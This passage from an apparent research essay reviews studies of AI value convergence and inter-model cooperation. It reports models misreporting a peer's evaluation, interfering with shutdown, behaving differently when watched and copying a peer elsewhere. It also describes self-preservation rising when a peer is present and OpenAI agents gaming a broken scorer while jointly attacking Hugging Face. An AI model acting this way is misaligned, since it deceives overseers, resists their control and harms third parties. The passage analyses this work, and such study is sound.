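It is also unclear how much such preferences affect behaviour. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as an incentive for better work and found no reliable effect.

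### Inherited agreement

To study where some of the agreement comes from, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six developers two questionnaires about what the world is like. In one, the models agreed on about half of the 119 positions. In the other, they rated the world on average as less good, safe, enticing and alive than a sample of 5,171 people had.

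The researchers then compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, its ratings for "good", "safe" and "alive" were in the human range. Afterwards, its ratings were below that range and close to the other models' ratings. The low ratings that the models share may therefore come from post-training rather than from the text they learned from. However, the comparison covers only one model and doesn't show which part of post-training lowered the ratings.

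A larger experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could train models on non-overlapping collections of text, put each through several kinds of post-training, and measure their preferences at different levels of capability. If only models that shared text or post-training grew alike, the similarity would come from what they shared. If models with neither in common still grew more alike as they became more capable, that would support the old conjecture that good reasoners converge on the same final values. It wouldn't prove the conjecture, because even the separate collections would consist of human writing.

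### Conversations that end alike

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described conversations in which copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with very few words. Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

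This somewhat resembles Newsome's prediction that intelligent minds would converge on something like Buddhahood. But the two speakers were copies of one model, so they had the same values from the start.

Scott Alexander suggested that each copy reflects the other's positive tendencies back slightly more strongly. If each reply is 10% more effusive than the one before, the conversation is about 17 times as effusive after 30 replies. A tendency too weak to notice in a single answer could therefore dominate a long conversation. If this explanation is right, conversations between copies of a model with different tendencies should end differently.

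Ko and Geiping's experiments fit this prediction. The researchers had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and turned each reply into a point in a 384-dimensional space, where similar texts lie close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a separate region from those of other models. This also happened when the researchers removed the roles of supporter and opponent.

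When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. The figure ranged from 68% for two small OpenAI models to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Some models also influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners, and they picked up its tendency to comment on the conversation itself.

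Models that came to sound alike didn't necessarily agree. Grok 4.1's replies as supporter and as opponent became similar in this space, but the positions they expressed remained different.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested seven models in longer conversations, each with a copy of itself. Four models, from four different developers, settled into the spiritual state. The other three mostly didn't. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the four and its Claude Haiku 4.5 among the three, so sharing a developer is neither necessary nor sufficient for two models to behave alike. The researchers think the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than a particular model's characteristics, but the three exceptions suggest that the model matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the conversations, so a model that reaches the state was judging whether the others had reached it.

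These conversations made the models more inclined to say on the questionnaires that truth is relative and that nature is conscious. To test whether talking can also change goals, researchers could give two models incompatible goals, let them talk until they sounded alike, and then have each act on its own. If a model given the goal of making paperclips still made only paperclips, the conversation would have changed its style and perhaps some of its stated beliefs, but not its goal.

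### Protecting another model

Some experiments come closer to testing whether one model cares what happens to another. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave models ordinary office tasks, such as evaluating another AI, in which doing the job honestly would lead to the other AI's shutdown or deletion. All eight models sometimes protected the other AI against their instructions, though nobody had told them to protect it. They misreported its results, interfered with the shutdown, behaved differently when they thought someone was watching, or copied the other model elsewhere. Rates reached 99% in some cases and were higher for peers that had been cooperative, but the models also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

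Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) presented this behaviour as something AI models do for fellow AI models. A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested that interpretation by replacing the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. Across four models, the rates of protecting the human and protecting the AI did not differ significantly. About 50 runs per condition are too few to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but the results show no sign of special loyalty among AIs. The models may have learned from human writing that it is unkind to get a colleague fired.

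The replication found the same general trend with the peer's cooperativeness, though Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Its other results don't suggest that capability drives the behaviour. In one model family ranging from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the smaller models generally protected peers more. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often.

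A peer can also change how a model treats its own survival. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had models make shutdown decisions about themselves, with or without information about a peer. The information raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. The four models didn't all behave alike, however, and one of the patterns Yang describes is full compliance. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* discusses experiments in which models always accepted shutdown in simple scenarios if their instructions contained no conflicting goals. Some apparent self-preservation may therefore be an attempt to follow unclear instructions.

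None of these experiments varied what the peer would do if it survived. Varying this would be the most informative change, because an agent that values another's optimisation should want it to pursue its goal, not just to exist. Researchers could tell the model that the peer will help with the model's task, work on something unrelated, or undo the model's work. They could also offer to keep the peer running but permanently idle. If the model protected an idle peer as often as an active one, it would be showing concern for the peer's survival but not specifically for its optimisation.

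### Twelve hundred agents and a common problem

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of their hacking skills, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents divided up work, carried out tasks that other agents assigned them, and did things that none could have done alone.

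This is impressive cooperation, but the agents had little to disagree about. OpenAI had made all of them, and many were copies of the same model. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they had the same goal of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. If one agent found a method, the others could use it too, and its success took nothing away from theirs.

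Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments for the group. In some cases this was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because the agents believed the scorer would reject their work anyway and thought they had little to lose.

Even agents with something to lose could have made the same choice without caring about each other. Suppose 50 agents each have a 2% chance of passing alone. Each can give up that chance to run an experiment, which has a 1% chance of finding a method that works for everyone. If all 50 run experiments, each has about a 39.5% chance of passing. An agent that held back while the other 49 ran experiments would have about a 40.1% chance, so each has a small incentive to hold back. But if copies of one model expect to choose alike, as in Hofstadter's game of letters, each is choosing between a 39.5% chance if they all experiment and a 2% chance if none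 do, so it will run the experiment. That would be cooperation through correlated decisions, though METR's findings don't show that the agents reasoned this way.

The evidence has other limits. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and those agents were often unreliable. Some of the activity was also missing from its data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for these terms. At least one of the agents being investigated refused to take part after judging the activity malicious, so even agents from the same developer in the same situation didn't fully agree.

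One could test why the group cooperated by rerunning a harmless version with a fixed number of passes, so that each agent's success lowered the others' chances. If copies of one model kept sharing what they found but models from different developers stopped, the copies' common origin would matter. If both stopped, the common interest was probably the main reason they had cooperated.

### Paying for someone else's staples

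A more direct test would use models with different goals. Researchers could train one developer's model to make paperclips and another developer's model to make staples, then let the paperclip maker use some of its own matter to make the staple maker more capable. The staple maker could never return the help or find out who gave it. The agents that Harris and Suo put on a board also had unrelated goals, but they were very simple and had no way to give this kind of help.

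A paperclip maker that cared only about paperclips would give nothing. If it did give something, a few changes to the experiment would help explain why.

| Change to the experiment | What it would suggest if the model gave only after the change |
|---|---|
| The recipient is a copy of the giver that makes staples | Correlated decisions, or favour towards its own kind |
| The recipient also makes paperclips | A common goal |
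| The recipient can repay the gift | Trade |

A model might also give something up for the staple maker in the original version. Researchers would then have to offer it a simple machine that made just as many staples without pursuing any goal. If the model gave up as much for the machine, it would value staples. There would be some evidence that it valued another agent's optimisation only if it gave up more for the staple maker.

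The most likely cause of a false positive is helpfulness. Developers train assistants to help whoever they deal with, and this habit might survive the training to make paperclips. The experiment would therefore need a version using models never trained as assistants.
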